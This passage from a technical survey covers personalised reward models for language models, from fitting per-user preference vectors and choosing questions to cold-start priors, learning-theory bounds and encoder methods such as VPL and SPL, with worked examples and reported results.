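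Without a penalty, further steps would keep making the vector longer. The vector $(1,-1)$ already ranks all four pairs correctly, so multiplying it by ten brings all four probabilities closer to 100% and lowers the loss. Statisticians call such data perfectly separable, and a few answers from one person often are. The penalty stops this growth. With $\lambda = 1$, the minimum is at about $(0.63,-0.68)$ and the predicted probability for the new pair is 66%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the minimum is at about $(1.87,-2.34)$ and the probability is 89%. Both fits rank the new pair the same way, but after four answers the model's confidence depends heavily on the developer's choice of penalty.

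The penalty also determines the weights for qualities that no question has tested. If the two responses in each of the four pairs had been equally formal, every formality weight would fit the answers equally well, and the penalty would set that weight to zero. LoRe's weights can't grow without limit even without a penalty, because they must be nonnegative and sum to one.

### Choosing the next question

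Some questions teach the system more about a user than others. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, shows what the answers so far have left uncertain:

$$H(w) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \sigma'(w^\top d_t)\, d_t d_t^\top + \lambda I.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. The answers determine the weight well where the loss rises steeply around the fitted vector, but where the loss is nearly flat, quite different weights would fit almost as well. The factor $\sigma'$ is largest, at 0.25, for a pair whose predicted probability is 0.5, and close to zero when that probability is near 0 or 1.

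For the four answers above and $\lambda = 1$, the Hessian at the fitted vector is about

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1.56 & 0.02 \\ 0.02 & 1.44 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The penalty contributes 1 to each diagonal entry, and the answers contribute the rest, 0.56 for detail and 0.44 for formality. The estimate is less certain for formality, so the next question should show two responses that differ mainly in formality.

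Shenfeld and colleagues generalize this by choosing the pair with the largest $\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}$. Among differences of equal length, this value is largest along $\nu$, the eigenvector of $H^{-1}$ with the largest eigenvalue, where the loss is flattest. In the example, this direction is almost purely formality. Instead of searching a dataset for a suitable pair, the system can try to generate one response with base rewards $\nu/2$ and another with $-\nu/2$. It starts with a random question, then refits the vector and recomputes the Hessian after every answer. The rule comes from an error bound on $w$, but the size of the bound does not affect which question comes next.

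With this rule, 15 questions gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones. Language models simulated the users in this test, so the reduction may be different with real people.

### Meta Reward Modeling: learning where to start

Starting a new user's vector at zero amounts to assuming that they have no preferences. *One Adapts to Any* introduces Meta Reward Modeling, which learns a better starting vector $w_0$ in the population stage. It uses meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt well to new tasks, and treats each user as a task.

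Training rehearses the arrival of a new user. It splits each seen user's pairs into a small support set and a larger query set, and takes one gradient step on the support set:

$$w_i = w_0 - \alpha \nabla_w L_i^{\text{support}}(w_0),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. It then measures the loss of $w_i$ on the query set and adjusts both $w_0$ and the base rewards to reduce that loss. The aim is a $w_0$ from which a single step helps as much as possible, which need not be the average user's vector.

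In the four-answer example, suppose training had produced $w_0 = (1,1)$. One step of size 1 then moves the vector to about $(1.44,-0.44)$, and the new pair gets 72%, almost the same as when starting from zero. The starting vector was wrong about formality, so the answers on formality were surprising and produced a larger correction.

The method also gives more weight to users whom it fits poorly. It multiplies each user's query loss $L_i$ by $\sigma\big((L_i - \tau)/\gamma\big)$, where $\tau$ is the median loss in the training batch and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight changes around $\tau$. This gradual weighting worked better than keeping only the hardest users.

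The table shows accuracy on unseen users, averaged over 20 random splits. Each new TL;DR user supplied 50 labels, while PRISM users supplied only the few they had.

| Method | PRISM (%) | TL;DR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| PAL | 61.4 | 65.9 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, same embeddings | 64.9 | 69.0 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.2 | 69.6 |

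The paper's headline gains come from the last row, where its method uses newer embeddings that the other methods didn't have. With the same embeddings as the others, it beat the pooled model by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on TL;DR. LoRe led pooled training on PRISM by ten points in its own paper but trailed it by one point here.

Removing the learned starting point reduced PRISM accuracy to 63.1%. Removing the extra weight on hard-to-fit users lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Even with this weighting, average accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users was 37.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. PRISM has so few test pairs per user that some people would score below 50% by bad luck alone, so this figure probably overstates how badly the method serves them.

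### FaST: the same questionnaire for everyone

PReF picks questions for each user, while *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) gives everyone the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with several possible responses. GPT-4o reads the whole questionnaire, without any user's choices, and proposes 20 features on which the responses differ, such as humor. A small language model then scores every response from 1 to 5 on each feature. These scores replace learned base rewards, so FaST needs no preference data from other users.

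The user picks one response out of $K$, and the probability of picking response $j$ is

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{w^\top \phi_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{w^\top \phi_k}},$$

where $\phi_j$ holds the feature scores of response $j$. With $K=2$ this is the Bradley-Terry model, and fitting $w$ is still a convex problem. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) uses the same formula to estimate a user's weights. A choice among four responses can carry up to twice as much information as a choice between two, although the user has more to read.

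Thonet and colleagues built two test sets. In DnD, ten fantasy characters choose among three actions in each game situation. In ELIP, eight users who prefer different levels of expertise, detail and tone choose among four answers to each general question. With 64 answers per character, FaST predicted 69.4% of new choices on DnD, compared with 63.9% for a reward model fine-tuned separately for each character. With 50 answers per user on ELIP, FaST predicted 75.3% and the fine-tuned models 72.0%. The fine-tuned models had memorised their data, with 96% accuracy on the DnD training questions. FaST fits only 20 weights, and its accuracy on ELIP dropped little with as few as 16 answers. Fitting the weights for all eight ELIP users took about 7 seconds on one CPU, while fine-tuning their reward models took about 50 minutes on a GPU.

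GPT-4o also wrote the responses and made every user's choices, which probably helps explain why the features it proposed fit those choices well. The best versions of FaST then fine-tune the language model for each user. With the model frozen and best-of-N used instead, the average gain on a five-point personalisation score was 0.22, compared with 0.51 for the best fine-tuned version.

### Premier: a new user as a mixture of old ones

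A short user vector is easy to fit, but some systems use much longer ones. *Premier* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapts an image generator to individual tastes and gives each user an embedding of 30,720 numbers. The embedding is fitted to images the user liked, using the generator's ordinary training loss. Eight such images are too few to determine that many numbers.

Premier therefore writes a new user's embedding as a linear combination of the embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_{1000}$ of 1,000 training users:

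$$e_{\text{new}} = \sum_{j=1}^{1000} c_j e_j.$$

The user stage fits only the coefficients $c_j$ and leaves the old embeddings and the generator frozen. Each training user had 40 to 80 examples, so their embeddings are much more reliable than any embedding fitted from eight images.

The test of this method covered 50 new users and used a model that predicts how much a person will like an image. With fewer than eight liked images, fitting the coefficients beat training the embedding directly. With longer histories, direct training scored better, though the images looked much the same. Restricting a new user to combinations of old users helps when data is scarce but limits the fit when there is enough data to learn more.

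The method also depends on having many training users to combine. The predicted-liking score fell from 0.70 with 1,000 training users to 0.50 with 100, while the unpersonalised generator scored about 0.40. For four tastes outside the dataset, such as the art style of the game Arknights, the researchers trained the embedding directly, even though they had only eight images for each.

### Cold start: what other users reveal

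Recommender systems have long faced the cold-start problem of serving someone about whom they know nothing. In the logistic regression above, the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ amounts to a guess about such a person. It is equivalent to assuming, before any answers, that the weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. If earlier users' vectors have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, a better-informed penalty is

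$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(w-\mu).$$

The prior pulls a new user's vector toward the average user's, most strongly on qualities where users differ little. Its covariance also lets an answer about one quality change the estimate for another. If people who like detail usually like worked examples too, a new user who chooses the more detailed response gets a higher estimated weight on both.

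Bose, Li and colleagues measured how much such correlations help in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026). Their method, CAPE, asks a simulated user about five of 15 criteria, such as tone or use of analogies, and infers the rest. Scores are scaled so that a response written without preference information gets 0% and one written with the user's full profile gets 100%. In four subject areas, assuming average preferences scored between 72% and 82%. CAPE scored between 77% and 87%, a gain of four to six points from five questions. Without the learned correlations, asking the questions scored barely higher than assuming average preferences.

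Choosing questions adaptively mattered much less. CAPE's five chosen questions did as well as six random ones, a far smaller reduction than PReF's. One reason may be that CAPE asks about a criterion directly, so even a random question gives a clear answer about that criterion, whereas a random pair of responses may hardly differ in the quality that is still uncertain.

CAPE learns from complete profiles of earlier users, which a new service won't have. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies a tutoring service that starts with no preference data. Its method, CODuel, fits a Bayesian logistic regression for each student and learns the distribution of weights from earlier students. On each of 24 questions, it shows the student two answers in different teaching styles, and its loss measures how far both fall short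 of the student's favourite style. Over 350 simulated students, the loss above the unavoidable minimum was 23–26% lower than when the method learned each student from scratch. By the last quarter of arrivals, the reduction had grown to 27–31%.

One competitor to CODuel learned only the population's mean. It did worse than learning each student alone for students with eight hand-written profiles, but did better on students assembled from a common list of traits. CODuel also models how widely students vary, and it uses what it has learned about the population only while that predicts earlier students' choices better than individual learning does. Without this check, it did 13% worse than learning from scratch in a simulated population whose members had nothing in common.

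CODuel can also show a less promising pair now if the answer should help later in the session. On the development data, this lowered the cost by only 0.5%, which was not statistically significant. This and CAPE's result suggest that, at least for simulated users, a good model of the population helps more than clever questions.

### Noisy answers

People don't always give the same answer twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it only slightly better.

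These figures suggest a limit on how accurate any user vector can be. Suppose each answer independently matches a person's lasting preference with probability $p$. Two answers then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so 68% agreement implies $p = 0.8$. Even a model that captured the person's lasting preferences perfectly would predict only about 80% of the answers correctly. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and the comparisons were about the use of personal memories.

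Noise distorts the vector most when there are few answers. If the user in the worked example had picked the other response on the third question by mistake, the differences would add up to $(2-1,\,-2+2) = (1,0)$. One gradient step from zero would then give $(0.5,0)$, which misses the user's dislike of formality, and the prediction for the new pair would fall from 73% to 56%. A system could ask how strong each preference is and give slight ones less weight. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* goes further and tests its models only on strong preferences.

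### Changing tastes

The logistic loss gives an answer from last year the same weight as one from today. This assumes that preferences stay fixed, which *One Adapts to Any* lists among its limitations, and the assumption affects any method that fits one vector to a user's whole history. It also affects which questions get asked when a system chooses them by uncertainty, because each answer only adds to the Hessian. As the estimated uncertainty about a preference falls, the system stops asking about it and may be slow to detect a change.

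A common remedy is to discard or discount old answers, but this also throws away what is still true. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, give the example of a user who changes their mind about length but not about formality. Their method keeps a matrix $A$ that plays a similar role to the Hessian. When a prediction is worse than usual for that user, it adds uncertainty back along the features $g$ of the response that caused the error:

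$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(r-\hat r)^2\, g g^\top,$$

where $r$ is the user's rating, $\hat r$ the predicted one and $\eta$ a constant. A cap keeps the uncertainty from exceeding its level before any data arrived. The system then tries responses of different lengths again and leaves its estimate for formality alone.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on PRISM by artificially changing users' preferences partway through. PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than always showing the response with the best predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. Models that never updated scored 0.480, which is worse than picking responses at random (0.537). PEARL keeps the language models frozen, but in addition to refitting a user's vector, it periodically retrains a shared network of about 100,000 weights.

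Even a system that keeps learning takes time to catch up when a user's interests change. In *PREFER* (2026), a method for summarising reviews, a simulated user's interest gradually moved from one aspect of a product to another. The learned weights lagged behind because feedback arrived only after each summary. A version that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better than one that didn't, probably because it kept showing the user aspects with low current weights.

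## How many answers per user the theory requires

Researchers have fitted user vectors to between four and 100 answers. Learning theory can show how the number needed grows with the length $K$ of the user vector, the number $D$ of values in an embedding and the number $N$ of seen users, but it doesn't give the exact number. Below, $m$ is the number of labelled pairs per user.

### PAL's two theorems

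Chen and colleagues analyse PAL-A, the version with ideal points, and restrict the shared function to a linear map $f(x)=Ax$, where $x$ is the embedding of a prompt and response together. Let $M = A^\top A$, and let $Q = -2MP$, where the columns of $P$ are the $K$ prototypes. The difference between two responses' squared distances from user $i$'s ideal is then

$$x_1^\top M x_1 - x_2^\top M x_2 + (x_1 - x_2)^\top Q\, w_i.$$

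All users share $M$, which has $D^2$ entries, and $Q$, which has $DK$ entries. Only the $K$ weights in $w_i$ are specific to each user. Without prototypes, each user would need a separate ideal point with $D$ coordinates. Gregory Canal and colleagues showed in 2022 that about $D$ labels per user are enough in that case.

The first theorem concerns new pairs for seen users. It bounds the excess error, which is the fitted model's average loss minus the lowest loss that any model of this form could reach. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess error is with high probability at most

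$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + KD + KN}{Nm}}.$$

The terms $D^2$ and $KD$ come from learning the shared part, which draws on all $Nm$ labels. The term $KN$ comes from learning the $N$ user vectors. Once $N$ reaches about $D^2$, the shared part adds almost nothing to the bound, which becomes $\sqrt{K/m}$. The number of labels needed per user then scales with $K$ instead of $D$. With five prototypes and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the size LoRe uses, that number falls from the order of 4,096 to the order of five, but this requires about $D^2$, or nearly 17 million, users.

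For unseen users, the second theorem gives a bound of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}.$$

The first term covers errors in the shared part that appear when it is applied to new users. This term shrinks only as the number of seen users grows, no matter how many pairs each user labels. The second term covers the error in fitting the new user's weights from $m$ answers.

Barreto and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the population stage without assuming prototypes. They bound the difference between a given reward model's loss on its training data and its loss on the whole population. For large $N$ the bound is roughly

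$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{m} + V_{\text{between}}\right)},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss across one user's labels, averaged over users, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss from user to user. More labels per user reduce only the first variance. With a fixed number of users, the bound therefore never reaches zero.

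This affects how a developer should spend a labelling budget. If the two variances are equal and the budget covers 1,000 labels, taking ten labels from each of 100 users gives a bound about 2.3 times as large as taking one from each of 1,000 users. In Barreto and colleagues' setting, the same person can be drawn again, so taking one label per draw still builds up a record of each person. If nobody were drawn twice, the developer could learn how popular each response is, but not which preferences tend to occur in the same person.

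### What more answers buy

Quadrupling $m$ halves the term $\sqrt{K/m}$. With $K=5$, it falls from 0.5 at 20 answers to 0.25 at 80 and 0.125 at 320. The term for the shared part doesn't change, so if it is 0.2, the total falls from 0.7 to 0.45 and then to 0.325, but never below 0.2. PAL-A seems to have reached such a limit on the length test, since going from ten to 100 labels per new user raised accuracy by only one point.

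None of this predicts accuracy, partly because the constants are large. With the scaling Chen and colleagues choose, the full second term is $3L\sqrt{K/m}$, where $L$ limits how steeply the loss can change with the score. For $L=1$, $K=2$ prototypes and $m=10$ answers per user, this term is 1.34, which rules nothing out because the theorem assumes a loss between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 1,800 answers per user. The first term is about 106, even before multiplying by its constant of 18, with 4,096-number embeddings and 1,500 seen users, as many as PRISM has participants.

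The bound also measures error relative to the best model of the assumed form, and nobody knows how good that model is. Even a perfect model can't predict every answer when users answer inconsistently.

Finally, loss differs from accuracy, which *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) defines as the share of pairs that the learned reward ranks in the same order as the true one. An estimation error reverses a pair only if it exceeds the margin, the difference between the two true rewards. An error of 0.3 in the estimated difference can reverse a pair with a margin of 0.2 but not one with a margin of 2. The same error in the user vector can therefore leave accuracy high on pairs where the user has a strong preference and near random on pairs where the preference is weak.

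A developer has to measure accuracy at several values of $m$ to find out how many answers are enough. Chen and colleagues did this and found that new users' accuracy came close to that of seen users after 20 answers on the length test and 40 in a numerical simulation.

### Bounds from above and below

An upper bound can be loose, so a large one doesn't prove that a user must give many answers. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, also prove a lower bound. They use the weighted sum of $K$ base rewards and allow the shared function to be non-linear. Their algorithm fits a new user's weights to $m$ labelled pairs, considers all the weights that fit about equally well, and chooses the way of responding with the best worst case among them.

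Their bounds concern the reward the user actually gets. The upper bound limits how much expected reward a new user loses compared with a target, such as the best possible way of responding. Leaving out constants and a small regularisation term, it is

$$C\sqrt{\frac{K\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{Nm} + \frac{K+\log(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The number $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many different sets of personal rewards the model can represent. The factor $C$ is large when the labelled responses poorly cover the kinds of response the target would produce. For example, if all the labelled responses are short, they are weak evidence about how much a user would like a long one.

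Park and colleagues prove that, for seen users with $K$ above six and enough labels per user, no method can guarantee a loss smaller than order $\sqrt{K/m}$ on every problem. This lower bound agrees with the upper bound when the first term under the upper bound's root is small, so the slow improvement comes from the problem, not the algorithm. This applies only to the worst case, and many real users may be easier to learn.

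The upper and lower bounds don't match exactly when the shared function is linear. In that case, $\log\mathcal{N}$ grows with the number of users because each one adds $K$ weights, so the first term doesn't vanish as $N$ increases. The upper bound is then $\sqrt{K}$ times the lower bound, which corresponds to a factor of $K$ in the number of answers. With nine base rewards, the theory therefore determines how many answers a user needs only to within a factor of nine. Park and colleagues leave this gap for future work.

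### The bias of a shared adapter

Park and colleagues assume that every user's true reward fits the shared form exactly. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption and calculate how much worse the results are when users don't fit. They personalise a reward model with LoRA adapters. User $i$'s change to a weight matrix is $\Delta_i = U V_i$. All users share the matrix $U$, which has $K$ columns, while each user has their own $V_i$, which has $K$ rows of $d_2$ numbers. $V_i$ is therefore much longer than the user vectors above unless $d_2 = 1$. The number of labels needed per user grows with $K d_2$.

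Let $\Delta_i^*$ be the change that would reproduce user $i$'s true reward. Putting all users' matrices side by side gives one large matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, which measure how strongly users vary along each direction. A shared $U$ can capture at most $K$ directions. The bound on user $i$'s lost reward is the square root of a sum that contains two terms for what it misses:

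$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma_{\text{tail}}}{N}} + b_i, \qquad \nu = \frac{\sigma_K^2}{N}, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{tail}} = \sum_{j>K}\sigma_j^2.$$

Here $b_i$ is the squared distance between user $i$'s true change and its best approximation within the $K$ directions. The other terms in the sum shrink as users label more pairs, but these two terms stay the same. They are zero only if every user's true change lies within the same $K$ directions.

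To see how the two terms differ, suppose 99 users need a change of size 1 along a length direction, one user needs a change of size 1 along a humour direction, and $K=1$. The best shared direction is length, so $\Sigma_{\text{tail}} = 1$ and the first term is about 0.1 for everyone. The second term is 0 for the 99 users and 1 for the other user. Its average over all users is only 0.01, which barely reflects the one user whom the shared part can't represent.

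The analyses by Liu and colleagues and by Park and colleagues both work best when users vary strongly along each of the $K$ shared directions. Park and colleagues require users to be diverse, meaning that $\sigma_K^2/N$ is large enough. Liu and colleagues say that similar users benefit most from sharing, but they want the same ratio, which they call $\nu$, to be large. They also need users to vary little along any other direction.

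### When users are diverse enough

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* makes diversity its central condition. It considers a finite group of returning users. In each round, one user asks something, sees a few responses and picks the best. The learner then refits the shared function and all user vectors to every choice so far. The learner is greedy, so it favours responses with high estimated rewards and never shows a response just to learn more. Its regret is the total reward users would lose if they received the response that the current estimate ranks first instead of their true favourite.

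"Diverse" has a narrow meaning here, unrelated to demographics. Imagine an alternative model with almost the right user vectors but wrong base rewards, and let $g(x,a)$ be the error in the base rewards for response $a$ to prompt $x$. The average squared error in users' rewards is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g^\top G\, g\big], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}_i\big[w_i w_i^\top\big].$$

The users are diverse if this quantity stays above some positive number for every such alternative that would give someone a worse response. Any mistake that matters for a recommendation must therefore also affect the choices users make. It is sufficient for $G$ to have full rank, meaning that the user vectors together span the whole space. With two base rewards, users at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ meet this rank condition, but a group whose vectors are all multiples of $(1,0)$ doesn't. With a single base reward, even identical users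 meet it if their weight isn't zero.

Diversity is sufficient because it makes wrong models fit the data measurably worse. The greedy learner discards them after enough rounds, and its total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Diversity is also necessary because without it, two models can predict nearly the same choices but recommend different responses. A learner can't distinguish them quickly, so its regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. The necessity result covers every learner that shows each response with a probability within a fixed factor of the original model's.

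However, diversity seems to follow from the other assumptions in both theorems, so the lower bound in the necessity result seems to describe a case that those assumptions exclude. Both theorems also assume that the possible models form a closed and bounded set, that scores vary continuously, and that each user's favourite response beats the runner-up by a fixed margin. If diversity failed under these assumptions, there would be wrong models whose scores came ever closer to the true ones while their recommendations stayed worse. In the limit, the scores would be exactly right and the recommendations still wrong, which is impossible. The paper's theorem for preference data collected in advance fits this reading, since it doesn't assume diversity.

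That theorem also shows that, with a fixed margin, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so halving it takes a constant number of extra comparisons instead of four times as many. Once the estimated scores are close enough to the true ones, every recommendation is exactly right.

The paper's simulation can't be used to estimate how many answers a person must give. Ten users, each with a ten-number vector, took part in 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 comparisons each. Most of the regret came early, but in one of the three runs the learner still made a mistake in round 379,720. All three runs used the same diverse group of users, so they don't show what happens without diversity. The learner also keeps changing the shared function, so the result doesn't apply to a new user whose vector is fitted to frozen base rewards.

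### How well the assumptions hold

PAL's theorems don't cover the non-linear network that Chen and colleagues used in their language experiments, or PAL-B, the version they recommend. The theorems also assume that training finds the weights with the lowest possible loss, which joint training may not do.

The assumption about comparisons is less realistic. It is that each compared item is an independent random point on a sphere in $D$ dimensions, so the differences between paired items cover all directions equally over many pairs. Two answers to the same prompt are much more alike than two random points, so even many labels may give no information about some of the user's weights.

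Choosing which questions to ask can reduce the number needed, but learning still takes many answers when the candidate responses have similar rewards. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) bounds the number of questions when the system selects pairs from a set of candidate responses. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to the number of features and inversely proportional to the square of the reward gap between candidates. Halving the gap quadruples the bound, until the gap is smaller than the allowed error. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* also chooses its comparisons, and its guarantees extend to some non-linear rewards. But they assume the features are known, so they don't account for error from learning them.

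All these results also assume that a user's preferences stay fixed. If the preferences change, quadrupling $m$ by adding older labels can make the fit worse.

PAL's second theorem also assumes that new users come from the same population as the seen ones. A service that expands into another country or profession may break this assumption. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even within one population, PAL fails for users whose ideal point lies outside the convex hull of the prototypes, which is the set of points that weighted averages of the prototypes can reach. In their simulation, every user's ideal point was inside the hull.

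Suppose the prototypes are ideal summaries of 40 and 100 words, and a new user wants 150. As this user labels more pairs, the weight on the 100-word prototype rises to 1, its maximum. The theorem does not account for this limit because it compares the fitted weights with the best weights PAL allows, which are also capped at 1. The excess error can therefore fall to zero while the user's summaries remain too short.

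Weights without these limits would solve this case, since $-0.83 \times 40 + 1.83 \times 100$ is about 150. PReF and the reward-feature model allow such weights on their base rewards. No weights can help a user who cares about something that the base rewards don't measure, and such users are more likely to hold uncommon preferences. Chen and colleagues suggest learning new prototypes as users arrive, which would mean updating the shared part of the reward model instead of keeping it frozen.

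## Encoders that infer the user from examples in one pass

An encoder is a network that takes a user's labelled pairs and outputs the user vector directly, so no separate optimisation is needed for each user. It is trained once, in the population stage, then frozen and run on each new user's pairs. With few answers, fitting a vector by optimisation works well only if the vector is short. With an encoder, the vector can be long and the reward can depend on it in complicated ways, but the encoder can only extract the kinds of information it learned to extract in training.

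### Variational Preference Learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced VPL, which later papers often use as a baseline. A language model first turns each prompt and response into an embedding. For each labelled pair, a small network called the pair encoder combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each pair, merges the results into a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $s_i$ for every entry of the user vector. The system then draws the vector at random from that distribution:

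$$z_i = \mu_i + s_i \odot \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A second network reads $z_i$ together with the embedding of a new response and outputs the reward $r_\phi(x,y,z_i)$. The vector has 512 numbers in the experiments with GPT-2 and 1,024 in those with Llama 2.

Write $q_\psi(z\mid D_i)$ for the distribution that the encoder, with weights $\psi$, computes from user $i$'s pairs $D_i$. Training maximises

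$$\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\psi(z\mid D_i)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+,z)-r_\phi(x,y^-,z)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi(z\mid D_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the usual reward-model objective with the user vector as an extra input. The second penalises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's distribution and a prior $p(z)$, typically a standard normal distribution. With that prior, the divergence for one entry with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ is $\frac12(\mu^2+s^2-1-\ln s^2)$, which is zero only when $\mu=0$ and $s=1$. The weight $\beta$ is a separate setting from the $\beta$ in DPO.

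Poddar and colleagues built simulated users from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored each response on four attributes. Each user always prefers the response with the higher score on one attribute. The dataset UF-P-2 has two types of user, one valuing helpfulness and the other honesty, and UF-P-4 adds types who value truthfulness or instruction following. In UF-P-2, the researchers removed every pair on which the two types agreed, so a model pooled across users could hardly do better than 50%. After reading at most eight labelled pairs, VPL with GPT-2 predicted 74.8% of choices on this dataset, against 49.8% for a pooled model.

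Further tests confirmed that the reward depended on the user's answers. VPL still beat the pooled model when a quarter of the labels it read were flipped. When half were flipped, the labels contained no information and the advantage disappeared. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the questions expected to reveal most about $z$ gave the same performance with half as many questions.

Every new user in the language tests belonged to one of the types in the training data. The encoder therefore only had to identify which of two or four known types a user belonged to from their answers, which is much easier than describing an unfamiliar person.

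### Posterior collapse

VPL can fail by becoming an ordinary pooled reward model. When this happens, the encoder gives every user the prior distribution, which brings the KL penalty to zero, and the reward network ignores the user vector. This failure, called posterior collapse, is known from variational autoencoders, the generative models that inspired VPL. Kim and Kim (2026) found it in VPL too, in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

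Kim and Kim counted active units, the entries of $\mu$ that vary noticeably between users. On UF-P-4, VPL had no active units with either of two Llama 3 models, at any of the three KL weights they tried. The table compares the accuracies they measured for the larger model, at a KL weight of $3\times10^{-6}$, with the original results. SPL is their own method.

| Test | Pooled (%) | VPL (%) | SPL (%) |
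|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2, Poddar and colleagues | 49.8 | 74.8 | – |
| UF-P-4, Poddar and colleagues | 53.5 | 61.5 | – |
| UF-P-2, Kim and Kim | 62.6 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| UF-P-4, Kim and Kim | 57.4 | 57.1 | 62.2 |

A pooled model can't reach 62.6% accuracy on pairs where two equally large groups always disagree. Kim and Kim's version of UF-P-2 therefore probably includes pairs on which the groups agree, which leaves less for personalisation to improve.

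The KL penalty alone doesn't explain the collapse. At the smallest weight, $3\times10^{-7}$, even a divergence of 1,000 would add only 0.0003 to the loss, while guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69 per pair. Kim and Kim suggest two other causes. The vectors are unreliable early in training, so the reward network learns to ignore them, and the text of the responses already gives it enough information to predict many choices. Once the network ignores the vectors, nothing counteracts even a tiny penalty, and the encoder's output drifts to the prior.

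Poddar and colleagues set the KL weight to zero in their UltraFeedback experiments. This removes both the pull toward the prior and the main thing that keeps the encoder's standard deviations above zero. The standard deviations may then indicate little about how uncertain the system is about a user.

Kim and Kim's remedy starts from an imaginary user who gives the opposite answer to every question. In a VPL model that had not collapsed, they saw that reversing the labels flipped the sign of the mean and left the variance almost unchanged. Logistic regression without a prior preference has the same symmetry. Reversing every answer turns each difference $d_t$ into $-d_t$, which turns the fitted vector $w$ into $-w$ and doesn't change the Hessian. SPL encourages this pattern with an extra loss:

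$$L_{\text{guide}} = \tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu')\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell')\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the logarithm of the variance, $\mu'$ and $\ell'$ belong to the opposite user, and $\eta$ sets the relative weight of the two parts. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, so the first term reaches its maximum when the encoder gives both users the same nonzero mean.

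SPL also passes the vector through invertible transformations, so its distribution doesn't have to be normal. These transformations handle information that reverses when the labels are swapped separately from information that doesn't. The reward network then adjusts how strongly the vector affects the score, depending on how clear the user's preferences are.

SPL did not collapse in any setting tested and took less than 2% more GPU time than VPL. It gained about five points on UF-P-4 but only one on UF-P-2. In the UF-P-2 run shown in the table, VPL had not collapsed, and 91% of its units were active. It still did no better than the pooled model, so a vector can vary between users without helping to predict their choices.

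### Neural-process rewards

Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, use a simpler encoder based on neural processes, networks that learn to predict a whole function from a few of its values. It encodes each labelled pair with a network $h_1$, averages the results and passes the average through a second network $h_2$:

$$z_i = h_2\left(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_1(y_j^+,y_j^-)\right).$$

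Each $y$ here includes its prompt. This version has no random sampling and no KL term. In training, the encoder receives zero to ten of a user's pairs, and the reward model is trained to predict the user's choices on 20 others. Because the encoder sometimes receives no pairs in training, the model can also serve a user who hasn't answered anything yet.

In a simulation with two types of user, accuracy rose from 75.2% with no answers to 88.2% with three and 97.2% with ten. On UltraFeedback pairs where helpfulness and honesty conflict, the model with ten answers performed nearly as well as two separate reward models, each trained for one type of user.

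Kobalczyk and colleagues extend the method to the language model itself. A second encoder takes a user's labelled pairs and outputs multipliers that adjust the model's computations for that user. The population stage uses DPO to train the language model and this encoder jointly. After that, only the multipliers change for each new user. The researchers call this design a prototype and tested it on a 2-billion-parameter model.

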